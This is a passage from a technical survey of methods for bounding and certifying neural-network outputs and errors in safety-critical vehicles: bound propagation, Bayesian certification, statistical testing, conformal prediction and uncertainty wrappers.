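Random masks also make the output harder to repeat. Suppose a runtime monitor rejects position estimates with a standard deviation above 0.5 m, and the exact dropout standard deviation for one image is 0.45 m. With ten forward passes and normally distributed outputs, the monitor would reject the estimate about 27% of the time. An investigator who replays the recorded image after an incident might see the monitor accept an estimate that it rejected in operation. A tester who runs the same case twice might record one success and one failure.

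Engineers can solve most of this problem by drawing the masks once and storing them. The system then runs the same small set of masked networks on every image, so its output is repeatable. The sampling error remains, though. If the stored masks happen to understate the spread for a certain kind of image, they will do so for every such image. But engineers can test the stored set before deployment and replace it if it performs badly.

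Analytic methods are not automatically repeatable either. The algorithm of Ahle and colleagues normally starts its search for shared patterns from random numbers, so those numbers must be fixed to repeat a result. Even calculations without random numbers can differ slightly between computers, because rounding depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. Pim and Pryer set the random seeds in their code but warn that results may not repeat exactly on a different type of graphics processor or with different versions of the software libraries. A development team therefore has to fix the hardware and software versions along with the network, and repeat its tests when any of them changes.

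## Guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs

Moment propagation takes a distribution of inputs and returns a mean and variance, which are estimates for a deep network. Bound propagation takes a set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a recorded one by at most two grey levels in every pixel. It returns a range that contains the network's output for every input in the set, though the range may be wider than necessary. Testing could not establish that the range contains every output, because even the 128-pixel runway images each have more than 10⁸⁹ such variations.

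### Passing intervals through the layers

The simplest method, interval propagation, gives every unit a lower and an upper limit. To find the largest possible weighted sum, the software takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. Swapping the limits gives the smallest sum. For example, if one input lies between 1 and 3 and another between 0 and 2, with weights 1 and −1 and b = 0.5, the sum lies between 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both limits gives the limits of its output, here 0 and 3.5.

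Suppose the input x to the two-unit network lies between −r and r. Each unit's output lies between 0 and r, so adding the intervals gives a range from 0 to 2r. The true range of the network's output, |x|, is 0 to r. The calculated upper limit is twice as high as necessary because it assumes both units can reach r at once, although they are never positive together. Interval propagation can therefore prove that the output stays at or below 3 only if r is at most 1.5.

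The variance-only methods ignored the same dependence, which could make their estimates too high or too low. With intervals, ignoring it can only make the range too wide. But the excess width grows from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final range is often too wide to prove anything useful.

### Bounding each unit with straight lines

The CROWN family of methods preserves some of the dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the calculation in detail. In outline, it goes as follows:

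1. Use interval propagation to find limits l and u for the sum z that enters each ReLU.
2. If l is at least zero, replace the ReLU with z. If u is at most zero, replace it with 0. Both replacements are exact.
3. Otherwise the unit may be on or off, so bound it with two lines: αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.
4. Start from the output and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, use the upper line where a unit has a positive coefficient and the lower line where it has a negative one.
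5. Insert the limits of the inputs.

For the two-unit network with x between −r and r, the upper lines are (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. Their sum is r because the x terms cancel, so the linear method finds the exact upper limit. It therefore proves that the output is safe for every x from −3 to 3, twice the range that intervals certify.

The choice of α can greatly affect how tight the bound is. If the last layer subtracts the second unit instead of adding it, that unit has a negative coefficient and the upper bound is r(1 + α), which equals the true maximum when α = 0 and twice the true maximum when α = 1. A version called α-CROWN searches for good values by repeatedly adjusting α in the direction that tightens the bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

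### Branch and bound

If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the software can split the set of inputs and bound each part separately. Splitting the two-unit network's range at zero makes even interval propagation exact. For x between 0 and r, the second unit always outputs 0, so the output lies between 0 and r. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x between −r and 0. One split extends the range that interval propagation can certify from ±1.5 to ±3.

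Branch and bound repeats this automatically. It sets aside every part it can prove safe and splits the undecided ones again. It can also split on a unit instead of the inputs, treating the unit's on and off cases separately. The small runway network described earlier has 32 ReLU units, so it has up to 2³², or about four billion, combinations of on and off. Good bounds rule out most of them without a separate check, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

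A run ends when the software proves the property for the whole set, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A timeout is not evidence for or against the property.

### From safe regions to probabilities

A proof that covers every x from −3 to 3 gives no information about how often x falls in that range. If x is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it falls outside 0.27% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, it falls outside 32% of the time, although the proof is exactly the same. To get a probability, an engineer has to add a distribution for the inputs. It then follows that

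P(proved unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − P(proved safe)

where the outer terms are the probabilities of the regions that the software has classified, provided the regions don't overlap. In the two-unit network, unsplit intervals certify x from −1.5 to 1.5, which leaves a probability of 0.134. One split reduces this upper bound to 0.0027, the true value.

Cameras are much harder because noise affects every pixel. If each of 128 pixels has independent normal noise, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean in every pixel contains only 71% of the noisy images. Proving the box safe would still leave an upper bound of 0.29 on the unsafe probability. To reduce that bound to one in a million, the box must extend to about 5.8 standard deviations, and a larger box makes the output bounds looser.

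Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, bound the whole output distribution. Like Krapf and colleagues, they use the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions. If the input density is piecewise polynomial with finitely many pieces, the probability that the output falls below a given value is a sum of integrals with exact formulas. They bound any other density below and above with piecewise polynomials, and the same sums then give guaranteed lower and upper bounds on that probability. For networks with curved activation functions, such as tanh, they build two ReLU networks, one whose output never exceeds the original network's and one whose output never falls below it.

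Guaranteed bounds provide the numerical error limit that Krapf's method lacks. In tests on three small public datasets, both Krapf's estimates and estimates from large random samples fell outside the bounds in places. However, the inputs must lie within a finite range, so an engineer has to cut off the tails of a normal distribution and count their probability as unsafe. For a single input cut off at five standard deviations on either side of the mean, that probability is about six in ten million.

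The method is practical only for small networks. Kofnov and colleagues illustrate it with a 12-unit network that classifies iris flowers from two measurements. In the worst case, the number of linear regions grows roughly as the width of the layers raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Real networks usually have far fewer regions, but the number still grows steeply.

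### Probabilistic hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, handle a network of that size by bounding only the probability that its output is safe. They cut the input space into boxes, which they call hulls, and always work on the undecided box with the highest probability. They draw random points in that box, keep mostly those whose outputs lie near the safety limit, and use them to decide where to cut. CROWN then classifies each piece as safe, unsafe or undecided.

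The method uses random samples, but its bound is guaranteed rather than statistical. The samples only determine where the cuts go, so unlucky samples make the bound looser but cannot make it wrong. The proof relies on CROWN and an exact formula for the probability of a box under a normal distribution.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. They also tested it on rocket-landing controllers, which have nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. They compared the method with ProbStar, a 2023 method for ReLU networks, and with plain branch and bound. The width in the table is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe output.

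| Networks | Method | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Probabilistic hulls | 0.015–0.076 | 47–386 s |
| ACAS Xu | ProbStar | 0.046–0.120 | 145–747 s |
| ACAS Xu | Plain branch and bound | no result | over 2 hours |
| Rocket lander | Probabilistic hulls | 0.08–0.65 | 13–34 s |
| Rocket lander | ProbStar | 0.36–0.83 | 117–225 s |

The hull method ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar on ordinary processors, so their times are not directly comparable. However, the hull method was also faster when neither ran in parallel. The team got the narrowest range, 0.9847 to 1.0000, on the network on which it had tried 250 combinations of settings, so the ranges for the other eight networks, which are 0.027 to 0.076 wide, are more representative.

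These widths are far too large for aviation. The best result puts the unsafe probability at no more than 1.5% under the assumed input distribution, whereas the target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. The 3,000 successful taxi runs in the earlier example would give a limit of 0.1%, though only with 95% confidence. The hull method can in principle reach any precision, but in the ACAS Xu tests it stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵. The best network must have ended with at least 1,500 such boxes, and every further improvement would require splitting many of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still scales exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. The rocket results show this problem with only nine inputs, where one width was 0.65.

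### Safe sets of weights in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) study the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in a fixed set. Their method samples the weights at random and builds a box around the sample by letting each weight vary by a chosen margin. It then propagates the input set and the weight box through the network together. If every output is safe, the box is a safe set of weights, and its probability counts towards a lower bound on the probability of safety.

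The propagation needs only a small change when weights vary as well as inputs. The product of a weight and its input takes its extreme values when each is at one end of its range. For a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and an input between −1 and 2, the products of the endpoints are −0.9, −1.1, 1.8 and 2.2, so the product lies between −1.1 and 2.2. Linear bounds also work and are tighter.

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to a collision-avoidance network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 512 units. For four safety properties, interval propagation gave lower bounds between 0.970 and 0.9999 in 26 to 136 seconds. Linear bounds raised the lowest figure to 0.980 but took about five times as long. On handwritten digits, the method handled networks with almost a million parameters. For a network with two layers of 512 units, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random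 draws.

The digit result covers a very small set of inputs. For networks with two hidden layers, the team allowed each pixel to change by 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about a quarter of the smallest brightness change an ordinary 8-bit camera can record.

A more basic difficulty is that a box contains less of the posterior probability as the number of weights grows. If the weights are independent, the probability of the box is the product of the probabilities for the individual weights. Three standard deviations either side of the mean cover 99.73% of the probability for one weight. For 1,000 weights, the box holds 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or 6.7%. For 10,000 weights, it holds about two in a trillion. With the same margins and 1,000 weights, a box centred on a random draw holds only about 10⁻¹⁵ on average, so even thousands of such boxes would together cover almost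 none of the posterior.

High lower bounds therefore require wide margins. The collision-avoidance network has about 7,200 weights and constants, so a box centred on the mean has to extend about 5.7 standard deviations each way to hold 99.99% of the probability. Interval propagation then has to allow for every weight being at its most harmful extreme at once. For a weighted sum of 512 equal inputs, that worst case is about 130 standard deviations from the sum's mean. Such a box can be safe only if the posterior is very narrow or the safety limit is far away.

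An assessor should also check how the software handles overlapping boxes. Wicker and colleagues merge them one dimension at a time to avoid counting any probability twice. Suppose one box covers the range from 0 to 2 in each of two weights and another covers 1 to 3. The smallest box around both has an area of 9, but the two original boxes cover only 7. The corners outside the original boxes contain unchecked weights, so the software must check the merged box again or divide the union into separate pieces.

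*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, extends the method to calculate upper bounds as well, and to bound the prediction that a Bayesian network makes after averaging over its posterior. Suppose the checked sets of weights hold 80% of the posterior probability and each gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.9. Even if the unchecked weights give that class zero probability, the average is at least 0.72. The method can therefore certify a decision without checking the whole posterior, but not when the checked part is negligible.

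For networks with about 5,000 parameters, the 2023 method took less than a second per property. The largest traffic-sign network, with 471,000 parameters and 2,352 inputs, needed special training to make it less sensitive to small input changes before useful bounds could be obtained. For one speed-limit sign, the method proved that the probability of the correct class stayed at or above 0.81 for all changes of up to two grey levels. For a meaningless sign, it proved that no class's probability could reach 0.75, so a monitor with that threshold would correctly treat the network as uncertain.

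Other researchers avoid the shrinking boxes by changing the posterior. Wicker and colleagues describe one method that requires the posterior to lie within a finite range, so that a finite box can hold all of it, and another that gives zero probability to weights outside the safe sets. Both make certification easier, but the guarantee then applies to a different Bayesian network from the one that training produced.

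A lower bound of 0.97 also depends on the posterior being right. It guarantees that at least 97% of the chosen weight distribution is safe, but that distribution is usually a variational approximation to the posterior, and the method does not check how accurate it is.

### Bounding the network's error

All the bounds so far limit the network's output, not its error. Even if a position estimate provably stays between 1.9 and 2.3 m for every slightly noisy version of an image, the aircraft could still be 3 m from the centreline. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) instead bounds the difference between the network and the true function it is supposed to learn.

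This requires an assumption about how fast the true function f can change. A Lipschitz constant L limits its slope:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

Suppose the network has the same slope limit and agrees with the truth to within ε at the nearest training point, a distance d away. Between that point and the new input, the network and the truth can each move by at most Ld. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so the error is at most

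2Ld + ε

With L = 2, d = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.45. The bound is distance-aware, meaning it grows as the input moves away from the training data. An ensemble whose members share the same bias lacks this property.

Ataei and colleagues tighten this bound with a design called K-DAREK. It first passes each input through a small network trained so that its slope stays below a chosen limit. It then passes the results through splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at selected points. The bound is the splines' possible error plus the product of the small networks' possible error and the splines' slope limit.

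The guarantee depends on L. Engineers can calculate a slope limit for the network from its weights, but L must also limit the slope of the unknown true function. Ataei and colleagues estimate L from the training data and state that the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. Without noise, the steepest slope between any two training points cannot exceed the true L, so an estimate based on these slopes is either correct or too low. It misses any sharp change that lies entirely between training points.

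To see what happens when L is too low, the team trained the network on noisy values of 10 cos(x) and recalculated the bound with smaller values of L. The true value fell outside the bound at 1.5% of test points with the full estimate of L, 6.6% with half the estimate, and 44.5% with a tenth of it. The network's predictions were almost equally accurate in all three cases, so good test accuracy would not have revealed that L was too low. The team attributes the 1.5% to noise, which is plausible because the theory assumes that noise has a fixed maximum, and the normally distributed noise in the experiment has none.

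The bounds can also be too wide to be useful. In another test, on cos(x), K-DAREK's bound was never violated, but the average error limit was 2.07, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1.

For some quantities, a reliable L comes from physics. If an aircraft taxis at no more than 10 m/s, then L = 10 m/s is a valid limit on how fast its position changes with time. No similar law limits how fast the correct position changes with the pixels of an image. Two images can differ in thousands of pixels because of a shadow and still show the same position, or differ in only a few and show different positions. The result can be a guaranteed bound if L comes from a physical limit, but it is an estimate if L comes from the training images.

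### How large a network current tools can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition in which tools try to prove or disprove stated properties of networks within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first. A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Participants proposed the problems and set the time limits, up to a total of six hours for each group of problems, so the problems reflect what experts consider worth attempting rather than what a particular vehicle needs.

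LeCates and Wu tested their own α-CROWN program, Luna, on 11 groups of problems from the 2025 competition. These five show the range of sizes. The times are averages per problem on a data-centre graphics processor:

| Problems | Parameters | Varying inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 3.8 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 3.9 s |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 13.3 s |
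| Metaroom images | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.1 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 14.5 s |

These times cover only calculating the bounds. Luna does no branch and bound, so a problem counts as finished even if the bounds are too loose to prove anything. Luna, using only ordinary processors, failed to return bounds within five minutes for 30 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems.

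The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what engineers can prove about a network. A network with 67 million parameters may be easy to bound if only two inputs vary over a small range, while Li's method still left uncertain probabilities for ACAS Xu, which has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The difficulty depends more on how many units can switch on or off within the input set and how close the outputs come to the safety limit.

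The taxiing network, with two million parameters, is small enough for these tools, provided they support all its layers. Choosing a useful set of images is harder. A box of two grey levels around one photograph covers a little sensor noise, but not a shadow across the centreline or another time of day. A box wide enough to include both the sunny and the shaded image would also include many meaningless mixtures of the two. The network would probably give unsafe outputs for some of these mixtures, so the proof would fail even if its outputs were safe for every real image.

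### Real-number proofs and floating-point computers

The mathematics behind these bounds assumes exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218.

Rounding affects a proof in two places. First, the verification software may round an upper limit down and report a bound slightly below the true maximum. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". Software can avoid this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but this makes it somewhat slower. Second, the network in the vehicle rounds its own calculations, so it doesn't compute exactly the function that the proof describes.

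The competition's organisers faced this problem when two tools disagreed. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this meant one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the opposite. This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on how the network is run.

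Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. The true answer to a competition problem is usually unknown, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, ACT, compares its bounds with the outputs of sampled forward passes. An output outside the bounds reveals a fault, but finding none does not prove that the software is correct.

For a safety case, engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit than they need. In the two-unit example, they might prove that the output stays below 2.99 and show separately that rounding in the vehicle's software can never change it by more than 0.01. If they later compress the network to 8-bit numbers to make it run faster, the output may change by much more, and they have to verify the compressed network itself.

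## Statistical guarantees from test samples

The earlier example of 3,000 successful taxi runs used random tests to bound a failure probability. This kind of bound depends only on the number of tests and failures, so engineers can calculate it without knowing anything about the network's layers.

### Tests without a failure

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails a random test. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, an engineer needs so many tests that a system with p = 0.001 would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

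0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log(0.05)/log(0.999) = 2,994.2

The engineer therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same number for false alarms in software that detects machine-written text, and sets out the conditions. The engineer must fix the system and the number of tests before seeing any results, and the test cases must be independent of one another and of the data used to build the system. The result does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.001, because that claim would need a prior distribution for p.

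For small p, the rule simplifies to about 3/p tests. A limit of one in a billion requires about three billion failure-free tests, a figure that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives for software in general. At 30 seconds each, that many taxi runs would take about 2,850 years of simulated time. If verification software proves the system safe for all inputs outside a region that holds 1% of the input probability, the number falls to 30 million failure-free tests drawn from that region.

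A system is likely to pass such a test only if its failure probability p is far below the certified limit. A system with p = 0.0005 fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, p has to be about one in 58,000 or lower. A plan that tolerates one failure is easier to pass but needs about 4,740 tests.

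### Bounds when some tests fail

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests needed to estimate any failure probability to within θ, with a probability of at most γ that the error is larger:

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.01. The formula gives ln(200)/0.0002, or 26,492 tests after rounding up. Halving θ quadruples the number of tests. Fremont and colleagues simulated 4,000 taxi runs and observed runway departures in 9.1% of them. If those runs were independent, the formula puts the true rate within 2.6 percentage points of 9.1%, with 99% confidence.

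Hoeffding's formula has to hold even if p is close to 0.5, where results vary most from one test to the next, so it is wasteful for rare failures. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is much tighter. For k failures in n tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that satisfies

P(at most k failures in n tests) = 0.05

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify control policies learned by trial and error. For the two-unit network, 27 unsafe outputs in 10,000 samples give an upper bound of about 0.0037, compared with the true value of 0.0027. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.015 for the same data.

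Approximations that work for common failures can mislead when failures are rare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests with a normal approximation, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With three failures in 8,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.0008, which seems to support a required maximum failure rate of 0.001. The exact binomial limit at the same confidence is 0.0011, so the tests do not support that requirement. The paper offers the formula for large samples, but its accuracy depends on the number of failures, and three are too few even in a sample of 8,000.

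### Rare-event sampling

Ordinary sampling is inefficient for rare failures because nearly every test succeeds. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they really occur and weights each failure to compensate. If the real input density is f(x) and the engineer draws from g(x), each failure counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1.

For the two-unit network, the engineer could draw half the inputs from a normal distribution centred on 3 and half from one centred on −3. About half the outputs then exceed the limit, instead of one in 370. With 10,000 draws, the typical error of the estimated probability is 2% of its value, compared with 19% for ordinary sampling. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. The output exceeds 6 about twice in a billion cases, and 10,000 draws centred on 6 and −6 estimate that probability with a typical error of 2.6%. Ordinary sampling would need about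 740 billion draws for the same accuracy.

The method requires the engineer to know the real density f well enough to calculate the weights, which is easy for x but very hard for camera images. The engineer also has to know roughly where all the failures are. If he overlooks the failures on the left and draws only from the distribution centred on 3, inputs below −3 turn up about once in a billion draws. An estimate from 10,000 draws will then be about 0.00135, half the true value. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the mistake, because each run gives nearly the same answer.

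A valid confidence bound is also harder to obtain, because the exact binomial formula requires every failure to count equally. Hoeffding's inequality allows unequal weights if their maximum is known. If the engineer can prove that failures occur only above 3 or below −3, the largest weight is 0.022, and 10,000 draws give a 95% upper bound of about 0.0030, which is tighter than 0.0037. Without that proof, the engineer has to allow for a failure near x = 0 with a weight of 90, which makes the bound useless.

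Splitting, another rare-event method, breaks a failure into a series of more common steps. The probability that |x| exceeds 3 equals the probability that it exceeds 1, times the probability that a value above 1 exceeds 2, times the probability that a value above 2 exceeds 3:

0.317 × 0.143 × 0.059 = 0.0027

For a taxiing aircraft, the software could save each simulation in which the aircraft drifts 1 m off the centreline and restart it many times from that point to see how often the drift reaches 2 m. This works if smaller drifts precede failure. It helps much less if the network steers perfectly up to a runway intersection and then fails suddenly.

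### Bayesian driving controllers

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) applied Hoeffding's formula (which they call a Chernoff bound) to Bayesian neural networks that steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network receives a 64×48-pixel grey image from a front camera and picks one of several steering angles. Only the last few layers have uncertain weights. The team approximated the posterior over these weights in three ways: Monte Carlo dropout with learned rates, variational inference with normally distributed weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores possible weights in random steps guided by the slope of the posterior, and its samples approach the true posterior if it runs long enough.

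The team measured two probabilities. Probabilistic safety is the probability that the car stays within a safe area for a whole run. Decision confidence is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior picks a steering angle close to the controller's. Both are success rates in random trials, so Hoeffding's formula applies. For safety, a trial is one simulated run, and for decision confidence it is one draw of the weights for a single image.

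In one experiment, the car started 10 m before a roundabout and had to take the first exit. All the training data came from clear weather at noon. Across several kinds of weather, the estimated safety was 0.91 for variational inference, 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.58 for dropout, each with an error margin of 0.05. In theory, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should match the posterior best, but its decisions varied widely and more of its runs left the safe area than with variational inference. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it failed badly in rain.

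In another experiment, a stationary vehicle blocked the road 40 m ahead. The car slowed down if decision confidence fell below 0.7 or if the mutual information between weights and prediction was high. If confidence fell below 0.6, it braked and called for the driver. With variational inference, these rules raised the estimated safety in unfamiliar conditions from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, estimated safety was 1.00 and the car never called for the driver.

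The guarantees are modest. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs at 95% confidence and 1,060 at 99%, and the paper does not state which level it used. Even if every run succeeds, that margin allows a failure probability of up to 5%. The exact binomial bound would be tighter, since 738 runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.4% at 95% confidence.

These bounds apply to the modelled controller in runs drawn from CARLA's simulated road, under weather the team chose. Dropout's overall safety was 0.87 without rain, and its fall to 0.58 came entirely from the change in the mix of conditions, since the network stayed the same. To bound the probability of a real crash, engineers would also need evidence that the simulated images, traffic and braking match real ones, and data on how often each situation occurs.

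The guarantee for decision confidence is narrower still. It limits the error in measuring how many of the posterior's networks agree, but they may all agree on the wrong angle. It also applies to each image separately, so at 95% confidence and 30 images a second, up to 1.5 measurements a second could, on average, fall outside the margin of error.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) connects perception errors to the vehicle's behaviour more directly. The method uses labelled data to compute a confidence interval for the rate of each perception error, then blocks any action that could be too dangerous under some combination of rates within those intervals. The safety guarantee covers a limited number of future steps. It assumes that the true rates lie within the intervals and that the vehicle's dynamics are known.

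### Conformal prediction

Test samples can also provide a margin of error for each prediction. As *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out, training another model to predict the errors gives no guarantee that its predictions will match them. Conformal prediction sets the margin using measured errors instead. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

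1. Train the network and set aside n calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each calibration case an error score, such as the distance between the estimated and the true position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and take the score at that place in the list as the threshold.
4. For each new image, report every position whose score would be no larger than the threshold.

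With 999 calibration cases and 99% coverage, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 0.6 m and the network estimates 2.1 m, the reported interval runs from 1.5 to 2.7 m.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The interval contains the truth if the new score is among the 990 smallest, which has a probability of at least 99%. The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so a poor network gets valid but wide intervals.

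That probability is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. The actual coverage for a particular calibration set may be higher or lower than 99%. With 999 calibration cases, it typically deviates by 0.3 percentage points, and it is below 99% for nearly half of such sets. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 99% should use the 995th smallest score instead, which makes the intervals wider.

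### Coverage in rare situations

Suppose 1% of the images from a taxiing aircraft show a runway intersection, the most dangerous place for the method to fail. If the intervals contain the true position in every image without an intersection and in no image with one, overall coverage is exactly 99%, so a 99% coverage guarantee still holds.

Engineers can calibrate intersections separately, but 99% coverage requires at least 99 calibration cases in each group. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of cases, and the only valid interval is infinitely wide. The system must also be able to identify the group before its prediction can be checked.

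In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated forecasts of vehicle movements for four kinds of driving, using nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of real driving. Their network predicts several possible paths for each vehicle over the next eight seconds, and they measured errors along and across the vehicle's route. Because errors at successive moments are related, they set the thresholds with a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together. The percentages below are the share of cases in which at least one predicted path stayed close enough to the real one at every moment. The areas are averages over time and the predicted paths.

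| Scenario | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% | Area at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 82.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 529 m² |

The "roundabout" group consists of scenes at pick-up and drop-off areas. Shu and his co-authors describe all the results as very close to the targets, but coverage for lane changes fell below both the 90% and 95% targets. A shortfall of 1.3 percentage points could be chance if the test had 300 independent lane changes, but probably not if it had 3,000.

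The intervals are also too wide for many uses. An area of 1,313 m² is equal to a square 36 m on each side, which would cover most of a junction. Because the correct path isn't known in advance, a planner relying on the stated coverage would have to avoid the areas around all the predicted paths. Shu and colleagues recommend the 80% target for practical use, which allows one forecast in five to miss. Even then, only 1.1 seconds of an eight-second forecast at an intersection are usable by their risk measure.

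### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, developed a method that starts from recognisable operating situations. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced it. An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network unchanged and uses other information, such as a rain sensor, to place each input in a group with a measured error rate. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the construction:

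1. Engineers list factors that may affect the network, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian.
2. A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about these factors, divides the training cases into groups with different error rates.
3. The engineers run the network on separate calibration data that represent the intended use, and count the errors in each group.
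4. They replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence bound.
5. In operation, the wrapper finds the group for the current input and reports its bound. A separate check, for example of the vehicle's GPS position, estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended conditions.

An expert can read the tree and question it, which is hard to do with the spread of an ensemble. But the tree's uncertainty estimate can jump at the boundary between groups, such as when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 m. Gerber and co-authors tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but they take longer to run and are harder to interpret.

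In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the method to traffic signs. As a car approaches a sign, its camera takes a series of images, and the system chooses the answer the network has given most often so far. Over series of ten images, this vote reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. The wrapper's tree also used information about the series, such as how many of the answers agreed. The team calculated a bound for each group at 99.9% confidence, using at least 200 calibration cases per group. For 65.9% of the test cases, the bound on the error probability was 0.72%.

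The confidence level applies to each group separately. The tree could have up to 256 groups, in which case the probability that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 26%. Each bound also applies only to the average over the cases in its group. If "light rain" includes a few images with strong glare, the network may fail on most of those even though the group's bound is correct.

An uncertainty wrapper bounds the probability that a particular answer is wrong, while conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* and found wrappers more reliable for single answers. For sets of answers, they found that a combination of both methods adapted best to different situations.

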